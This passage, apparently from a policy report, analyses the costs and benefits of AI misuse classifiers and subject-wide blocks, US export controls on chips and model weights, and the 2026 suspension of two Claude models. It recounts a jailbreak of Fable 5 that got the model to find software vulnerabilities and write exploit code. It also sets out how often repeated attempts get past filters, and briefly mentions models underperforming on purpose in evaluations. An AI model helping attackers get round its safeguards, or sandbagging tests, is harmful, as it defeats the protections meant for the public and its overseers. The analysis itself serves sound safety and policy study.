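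Falling back to a weaker model lowers V, but it also lowers the benefit of blocking, because the attacker gets the weaker model's answer too. Suppose the weaker model gives a student 90% of the stronger model's value but gives an attacker only 20% of the uplift. Compared with blocking without a fallback, the student loses a tenth as much and four-fifths as much harm is prevented, so the break-even ratio drops from 2 million to about 250,000. A vaccine researcher may need the same expert knowledge as the attacker and may also get only 20% of the value, in which case the ratio stays at 2 million.

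Anthropic faced a different choice when it launched Fable 5, because it did not yet have a precise biology classifier that it trusted. According to Anthropic, the alternative to a very broad block was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. Compared with that delay, biologists lost little from the block, since they would not have had the model anyway, and everybody else got access earlier. This is a good argument for a temporary block, but it stops applying once a better classifier or a working vetting programme exists.

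### Repeated attempts and repeated flags

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A complicated attack usually requires more than one answer. If a filter catches 95% of attempts, an attacker who needs 20 answers would have to make 400 attempts on average and would set off about 380 flags. So a filter that cannot stop a persistent attacker may still give the developer plenty of evidence about the account.

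In theory, evidence from repeated flags builds up quickly. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser and each independent flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 190, one flag raises the probability of misuse to 0.19%, a second to about 27%, and a third to almost 99%.

Real flags are not independent, because the same honest user, such as a working virologist, may trigger them every day. If all the false positives fall on the 1% of honest users who are virologists, and the classifier flags half of their requests, the overall false-positive rate is still 0.5%. But the chance that an honest user's first two requests both trigger flags is now 0.25%, a hundred times higher than if the flags were independent. Two flags then raise the probability of misuse to only 0.36%, instead of 27%. A developer that closed accounts after two flags would mostly close virologists' accounts.

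Attempts are not independent either. A classifier that blocks a question once will probably block a light rewording of it, so the chance that at least one of ten similar attempts succeeds may be less than 40%. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can keep using it.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that in network security, acting on every alarm is expensive because so few users are hackers, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. An AI developer would often do better to check a flagged user's employer than to wait for a third flag, because the employer is new evidence, while a third flag may only confirm that the user works on viruses.

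### What the developer does not know

A developer can estimate its false-positive rate by reviewing a sample of blocked requests, and can ask customers what problems the blocks cause them. It knows much less about how many users intend harm, how often skilled attackers get past its filter, how much the model helps them, and how much damage they would do.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to combine guesses about these quantities:

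expected yearly harm = number of attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they are willing to work, and safeguards use up some of that time. For example, a novice who gives up after 100 days and spends 40 of them evading filters has the same chance of success as one who works for 60 days with an unprotected model. The uplift is the expected harm with the protected model minus the expected harm with no model. The method assumes that attempts are independent and does not count the loss of legitimate use. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

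Work by Clymer and colleagues suggests one way to avoid a subject-wide block. In their simulation with example settings, a newly discovered universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk above the developer's limit. A developer with that much time could judge requests individually and restrict the subject only if its filters failed. But it would have to notice the failure, and they concede that the approach works poorly for attacks that need little time or few requests.

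*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) comes closest to a full cost-benefit study, but it compares ways of releasing a model, not ways of filtering requests. The options are controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Commey compared them under 2,048 combinations of 13 assumed inputs, and controlled access came out best in 18.3% of them. That share was 7.7% with narrower ranges for the inputs and 32.3% with wider ones, so the result depends largely on the choice of assumptions. An October 2025 report by RAND, a US research organisation, works backwards to identify what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

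Commey's model is more useful for thinking about how long a restriction stays worthwhile. If blocked attackers acquire a substitute at a constant rate λ, the share of the original uplift that the restriction still withholds after t years is

e^(−λt)

At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, 39% of a block's value remains after one year. In the biology example, that would raise the break-even ratio from 2 million to about 5 million. Sytsma (2026) adds in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall after its first demonstration, which gives more people a reason to acquire it. Opportunistic attackers usually have fewer substitutes, so a block stays useful against them for longer.

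Estimates of the damage come mainly from surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at fixing failed experiments. Most expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. If AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, the median risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and synthetic DNA companies had to screen customers and orders.

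That last reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average, worth $8.5 billion at $10 million each. Suppose, generously, that AI filters were responsible for all of it and that a good classifier achieved 95% of it. A subject-wide block could add at most $425 million a year, enough to justify at most 85 million wrongful blocks a year at $5 each. A widely used model could plausibly receive that many biology requests in a few weeks, so the block would cost more than it saved. But if the typical epidemic killed 10 million people instead of 100,000, the block would justify up to 8.5 billion wrongful blocks a year and might well be worth it.

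The probabilities are just as uncertain. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. They then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Of the novices who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The forecasters' median estimate then fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

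If uplift really were zero, no block would be worthwhile. But the trial tested much weaker models than Fable 5, which Anthropic believes could give a malicious user significant uplift. The forecasters raised their median forecast to 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

### Catastrophic biology and ordinary cybercrime

Cybercrime is more common than biological attack and usually does far less damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing limits on expected harm, which depends on both frequency and severity, and modelling cyber and biological risks separately.

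If 1,000 of 1,000,000 cybersecurity requests are harmful, the same classifier as before stops 950 of them and about 5,000 harmless requests, so 16% of its blocks are correct. Blocking the whole subject would stop the other 50 harmful requests, but also about 994,000 more harmless ones. That would be better only if a harmful request did more than about 20,000 times as much damage as a wrongful block.

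Ordinary cybercrime probably falls well short of that. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransom payments of $4.4 million by Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million by the casino company Caesars in 2023 and $19 million by a law firm in 2026, and notes that recovery and disruption add to the cost. If a harmful answer raised the chance of a $10 million loss by 1 in 1,000, the expected damage would be $10,000, or 2,000 times the cost of a $5 wrongful block. That easily justifies the classifier but not the subject-wide block. A wrongful block may also cost more than $5 in cybersecurity, because a defender who cannot get help may leave a flaw open to attackers.

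*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, worms (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine) would plausibly do billions of dollars of extra damage a year. This risk supports a strict limit on writing advanced exploits, but not on the rest of cybersecurity.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) draws such distinctions by rating requests on how much they contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much they help defenders, how often legitimate users make them and how technically complex they are. Biology could be divided in the same way. Even if the potential harm justifies blocking virology, it doesn't justify blocking questions about giraffes, where both p and u are far smaller.

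### Tiny probabilities and vast harms

Critics distrust any calculation in which a large enough disaster can outweigh everything else. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems to justify paying. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that critics of AI regulation think the threat is not imminent and that regulators must give it less weight the less likely it is. One of them, the legal scholar John McGinnis, sees "an overwhelming case" against current regulation aimed at existential risks, because it would obstruct progress that brings extraordinary benefits.

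*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a related problem, which is that a regulator may greatly overestimate the probability or severity of a catastrophe. In the biology example, suppose a harmful request does 200,000 times the damage of a wrongful block, but the developer believes it does 2 million times the damage. The developer would choose vetted access when the classifier was the better policy, and would wrongly block about 395,000 more requests per million than the classifier would. Users would bear the harm of those blocks, and no later event would reveal the mistake.

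The economist Charles Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1% probability of catastrophe would justify action on a large economic scale, because life is so valuable. Some regulators go further and give large accidents more than proportional weight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the Dutch nuclear industry, where an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. It also notes that few regulators seem to have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis of how much risk to accept. AI developers disagree about how much to accept, as shown by the wide variation in refusal rates between companies in *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

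The critics' objection is weaker against biological safeguards in general than against subject-wide blocks. Any one request is very unlikely to lead to an epidemic, but there are many requests, and a yearly risk of 0.3% or 1.5% is well above the probabilities that make Pascal's mugging absurd. People insure their houses against smaller risks. The extra protection from also blocking requests that a good classifier would allow is much more speculative, because it depends on stopping a handful of dangerous requests that the classifier misses, and nobody has counted those.

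*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a position between the two sides, that of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. For catastrophic risks, he would require regulators to choose the least costly means of achieving their ends, but not to show that benefits exceed costs. By that standard, a developer that can vet biologists and run a classifier on their requests has little reason to block every request. In the example, the total block would prevent one more harmful request in every 200 million, while turning away about 119 million harmless ones.

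## Where do export controls draw the line?

A government can restrict every company under its authority, while a developer can restrict only its own models. Governments already use export controls to keep dual-use goods from rivals and weapons programmes. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces most of the rules for dual-use items. A company needs a licence from BIS to send a controlled item abroad unless an exception applies.

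### Lists and end uses

A *list-based control* identifies an item by its technical properties. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, each with a code, and the code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The main measurement in that entry is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used to train AI models, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives its total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. Under the 2023 version of the US export control entry for advanced chips, a TPP of 4,800 was enough to put a chip in the most tightly controlled group. An exporter can work out a chip's TPP from its data sheet without knowing anything about the customer. Whether the sale needs a licence then depends mainly on the destination.

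An *end-use control* depends on what the buyer will do with the item, or on who the buyer is. An ordinary industrial pump may need a licence if the seller knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant. Under these rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. End-use controls therefore leave most trade unrestricted but require sellers to investigate their customers.

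Export controls that list items restrict them by capability, and controls on purposes restrict them by use. Controls on recipients fit neither description well. For example, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to its office in another country. BIS wrote this requirement as an end-use control, then moved it to the list-based section of its regulations in January 2025 as part of a larger rule. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the larger rule, companies asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it did.

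Some rules combine the two approaches. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 sets conditions for selling chips of the H200 class, the successor to the H100, to China. A seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to US customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

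### Deemed exports and hosted models

US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. If a US company shows controlled chip designs to an Iranian engineer in its California office, this is a *deemed export* to Iran, and the company needs a licence. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, but AI companies also employ many researchers on temporary visas. Putting model weights on the control list can therefore affect who may work on a model as well as where the company may send it.

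It is less clear whether a foreign customer who types a question into a hosted model receives an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how BIS treated earlier forms of remote access. In January 2009, BIS advised that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. In other opinions, it said a company could let foreigners use software on a US server without exporting anything, provided they could not download the software and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

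By that reasoning, someone in Kenya who asks Claude to summarise a contract receives no export, because the weights stay on the server and the summary is harmless. But if the user asks for the design of a missile guidance system and the model produces a good one, the answer itself might be controlled technology, even if nobody at the developer had seen it. The BIS opinions don't settle the matter, because BIS wrote them about rented computers and ordinary software, years before models could generate technology of this kind. BIS can also revise these interpretations. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic avoided some of this uncertainty by naming models and barring foreigners from them.

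### Why the AI Diffusion Rule controlled weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control models directly. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added model weights to the control list for the first time. BIS cited US intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

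The new list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. A common approximation for a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens of text would just about reach the threshold. Training it would take almost ten months on 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed. BIS chose to measure training compute because it considered it "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model", according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025).

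BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) allowed companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories to store controlled weights in most of the world if the data centre met strict security standards. BIS would normally refuse a licence for recipients based anywhere else. The rule also covered deemed exports, but it exempted permanent employees of companies from the United States and those allies. An Indian researcher on the staff of a US laboratory could therefore have worked with the weights without a licence, though an Indian contractor might have needed one.

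The rule also applied to models trained abroad if the data centre used advanced chips made with US technology, as nearly all such data centres did. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this, since foreign developers might not know the rule applied to them or might ignore it.

BIS had several reasons to control weights instead of answers. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries abroad to buy chips they could not buy at home, and BIS considered such evasion an even greater danger with weights, because anyone with a copy can send it around the world instantly. Weights are also a specific file that a company can guard. A hosted model's answers reveal only a little at a time, and the host can cut off a customer. So the rule let approved foreign data centres sell API access to models and rent out chips for running them. BIS would prohibit these services only if it placed equivalent restrictions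 on computers in the United States.

The security standards tried to prevent people who could query a model from obtaining its weights. If a connection could carry all the weights out of the data centre within six months, the operator had to limit it to a narrow, closely reviewed API. For example, a model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each occupies two terabytes. A connection carrying about 130 kilobytes a second, far slower than ordinary home broadband, could transmit all of it in six months.

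### Open weights and the moving threshold

The rule did not cover any model whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model, as measured by widely used benchmarks. In effect, a closed model was controlled only if its training compute reached

the larger of 10^26 and the operations needed to match the best open-weight model

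If training a model to match the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company would not need a licence to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. This makes sense if the aim is to limit what the buyer gains, because the buyer could download an equally good model anyway.

The exemption also meant that a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but could publish them for everyone, including that customer, without one. This left publication, the most permanent form of release, to the developer's judgment. US export rules generally do not cover published information, and BIS did not make an exception for AI.

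### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Before that date, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months but was never enforced.

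BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule published in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. The interim rule took effect immediately, while BIS collects comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it removed entry 4E091. BIS kept a few parts of the Diffusion Rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips. It dropped its claim over models trained abroad, as Gayed (2026) notes in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

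The US control list no longer has an entry for model weights. General end-use rules probably still apply to a company that knowingly sends unpublished weights to a foreign weapons programme. Those rules depend on the company knowing the recipient's purpose, whereas the Diffusion Rule required a licence whatever the purpose.

### Renting chips from abroad

The main purpose of the November rule was to close a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in a third country, because the rental was not an export under BIS's 2009 opinion. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

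BIS attached an end-use control to the chips rather than declaring the rental itself an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

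Suppose a data centre in Chile orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. A seller who knows of the plan needs a licence, which BIS grants or refuses case by case. If the data centre signs the Chinese customer only after the chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get the licence. The operator cannot avoid the threshold by renting out 500 chips in Chile and 500 in Peru if it runs the two sites as a single network, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

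Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must also investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. A data centre that provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may face restrictions on future chip exports. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about whether these earlier arrangements were legal open to dispute.

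Legally, this is an end-use control, but it depends much more on the customer's nationality than on what the customer does. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese arms manufacturer face the same threshold, and their purposes matter only when BIS reviews the license application. The only exemption based on purpose covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. BIS considers these less dangerous to national security.

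The threshold is also low compared with what training a leading model requires. At 40% of maximum speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and a few hundred chips can run many copies of a finished model. But if a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, no single rental would exceed the threshold. The company would struggle to train one large model that way, since training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it could run separate copies of a model much more easily.

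The same rule also contains a more conventional control based on destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule treats a Malaysian university as a greater risk than a US cloud company in the same city, whatever either plans to do.

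### Access to chips and access to models

A company with enough chips can train its own model and run it without a provider's filters or monitoring. Training also takes far more computing than using a finished model does. Writing an answer takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the 500-billion-parameter model described above takes about 10^15 operations, or a hundred-billionth of what it took to train the model.

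Export rules have treated access to chips and access to models separately:

| What a foreign company wants | AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | Rules since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To buy advanced chips | Licence required worldwide, with exceptions for allies and small orders | Licence required for certain groups of countries, the five added in November, and companies based in China or other embargoed countries, wherever they operate |
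| To rent chips outside its own country | Approved data centres could not train models above the threshold for companies from outside the allied group | Licence required for the chips if a company from Macau or an embargoed country would get more than 12 million TPP |
| To get a copy of closed weights | Licence required above the compute threshold, with exceptions for allies | No list entry for weights |
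| To download open weights | No restriction | No restriction |
| To use a hosted model | Approved data centres could offer it | No specific control on asking a model questions |

The last row may be less clear for very large customers. A provider that dedicates 1,000 H100s to running a model for one Chinese company is arguably supplying computing power "for" that company, even if the company sees only the answers. The distinction is clear for an ordinary user. The November rule would not stop a person in Shanghai from asking Claude a question, although the provider's terms might.

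After the repeal, the US government still restricts the chips that a Chinese company could use to train an advanced model, but no entry on the control list stops a US company from selling a Chinese one the weights of a model already trained. Commercial interest mostly prevents such sales, since a developer that gave away its best weights would have little left to sell, but it doesn't stop a developer that decides to publish its weights.

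### Does training compute measure capability?

The Diffusion Rule's threshold would have worked badly by late 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 training operations. If 4E091 had still been in force, Anthropic could have exported those models' weights without a licence. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get more from each operation.

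Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate is constant, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ 6^t

If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. With faster progress, it would take only about 3 × 10^24. Either way, a developer could reach the ability that originally worried BIS while staying far below the threshold.

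Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time, whereas these figures suggest lowering it. The right choice depends on the purpose of the control. Raising the threshold preserves a lead over rivals by restricting only the few largest models, while lowering it keeps the control on any model that could help someone build a weapon, but covers more developers every year. BIS gave both national advantage and the prevention of misuse as reasons for the Diffusion Rule, but a single threshold could not serve both purposes for long.

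The exemption based on open-weight models did not solve this problem, because it was also based on a count of operations. Suppose a wasteful developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model worse than the best open-weight model, which an efficient developer could match with 10^26. The closed model would still need a licence.

Compute is an even poorer guide to how dangerous a specialised model is. One danger BIS described was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that gave non-experts instructions for making weapons. Such a model can be far smaller than a leading chatbot. The drug-discovery program MegaSyn, for example, needed only a laptop to design toxins.

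The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before a model exists. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the developer has trained at least part of it, and by then the weights are already there to steal. But a developer that knows its chips and schedule can calculate

training operations = number of chips × maximum speed × share of that speed achieved × time

The compute figure does not depend on how skilfully testers question the model, and a model cannot lower it by refusing to answer or by underperforming on purpose. A regulator can check the figure against purchase records and electricity bills, but needs the developer's cooperation. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high, so outsiders who rely on such estimates could put a model on the wrong side of the line.

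These advantages make compute more useful for deciding which models to examine than which to restrict. A government could require notice of every training run above a fairly low compute threshold, then base any restriction on tests of the finished model. European law is closer to this approach, since it uses compute thresholds to assign duties to developers. Small specialised models would still fall below the threshold and need one of their own.

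Controls on chips have a stronger basis than the 10^26 threshold because chips limit the size of a model, how many experiments a laboratory can run, and how many copies of a model it can operate. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on chips too. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a company that rents 700 H100s, just under the November threshold, can do work that would have required 4,200 a year earlier.

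## What happened when the United States barred foreigners from two Claude models?

The Diffusion Rule would have controlled copies of a model's weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The controls lasted 18 days.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the ban, President Trump signed an executive order that relied on cooperation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. It also required them to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. This is a capability threshold like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, except that the public cannot see the tests or the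 cut-off.

Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorises requiring a licence to release a model.

Anthropic launched the two models on 9 June, before the framework existed. But the government knew about the launch in advance and did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others on thousands of hours of attempts to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

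### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around those safeguards within days and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted officials.

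Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified threat to national security. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

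Anthropic did this because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The order covered a French student in Ohio but not her American roommate, though their accounts might be identical. It also exempted permanent residents, so a foreign passport would not have settled every case. Many people reach Claude through another company's software, which makes nationality harder to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to trace every internal tool that could send requests to the models and find out whether foreign staff used it.

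More time would have helped, but not enough for a mass-market product. Suppose 100 million people use a model, half of them are foreign nationals, and a document check catches 99% of those. Half a million people would still have unlicensed access, and the company would risk a penalty for each of them.

Nationality also poorly predicts who will misuse a model. The order would have cut off a British hospital but not an American criminal. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, objected that the same government favoured exporting advanced AI chips to China. European politicians took the shutdown as a warning about relying on US technology. Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right, since Americans lost access too.

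### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The letter cited as its legal authority a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

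The regulation is an end-use control, but Lutnick used it to impose a much broader restriction. He did not identify a military-intelligence use of the models, and the licence requirement applied to foreigners from every country, whatever their intended use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented.

Lawyers also doubted that answering a foreigner's question is an export, given BIS's earlier advice on remote access. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The rule on deemed exports requires a "release" of technology, and Claude's users never see the model's weights or code.

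The government could reply that a rival can distil a model by collecting enough of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's position more plausible. Some answers, such as information needed to build a regulated cyberattack tool, might count as controlled technology, which would support controlling those answers. To justify banning all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, so the legal argument depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was.

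Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. S&P Global (2026) reports that at a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

### What the jailbreak unlocked

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. A security expert cited by GeekWire, a technology news site, said the flaws were in at least four programs. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

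Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. An attacker could therefore have got this help from Kimi without any provider's screening, and by that measure the jailbreak provided no uplift.

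Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and it did not explain in its announcement how it prompted the other models. That matters because a model can more easily confirm a flaw when the tester already knows where it is. But outside experts reached similar conclusions. After reading a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic had given her, Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

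Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, so the government's reasons come from interviews and later testimony. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another source told Axios that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. Kessler testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He referred questions about that evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. The government has not published any test showing that the jailbreak gave attackers something new.

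Officials could still reasonably have worried that if the filters on Fable 5 failed completely, an attacker would get Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general sale, rather than just Opus 4.8, as when that model's filters fail. A bypass that reaches only routine work might be a first step towards one that reaches more. The multi-step jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute developed in about two days is better evidence for this worry than Amazon's report.

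But the same worry applied on launch day. Anthropic had said openly that it expected people to find jailbreaks, and many security experts think nobody can yet build a model without them. Press accounts summarised by Herrera and Nolan describe officials insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that would keep every advanced model off the market.

Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to the public only because it screened what people did with it. When officials stopped trusting the screening, they restricted the whole model, so the ban also stopped people from using it to translate contracts or write essays. A narrower response would have been to temporarily block all cybersecurity requests, much as Anthropic already did for biology. That would have interrupted a lot of ordinary programming, but far less than the shutdown did.

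### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. For these organisations, Lutnick replaced a nationality test with vetted access, which is much easier to apply because the employer knows who its staff are.

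Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This order makes sense for a government that distrusts the filters, because Fable 5 relied on the ones Amazon had bypassed, while Mythos 5 was protected mainly by Anthropic's choice of users.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which almost always blocks Amazon's technique. If weaker models could do the same work, the classifier prevented very little harm while giving programmers more false positives. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's own testing body, tested both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick issued the ban, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

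According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic went further in its own announcement, promising the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

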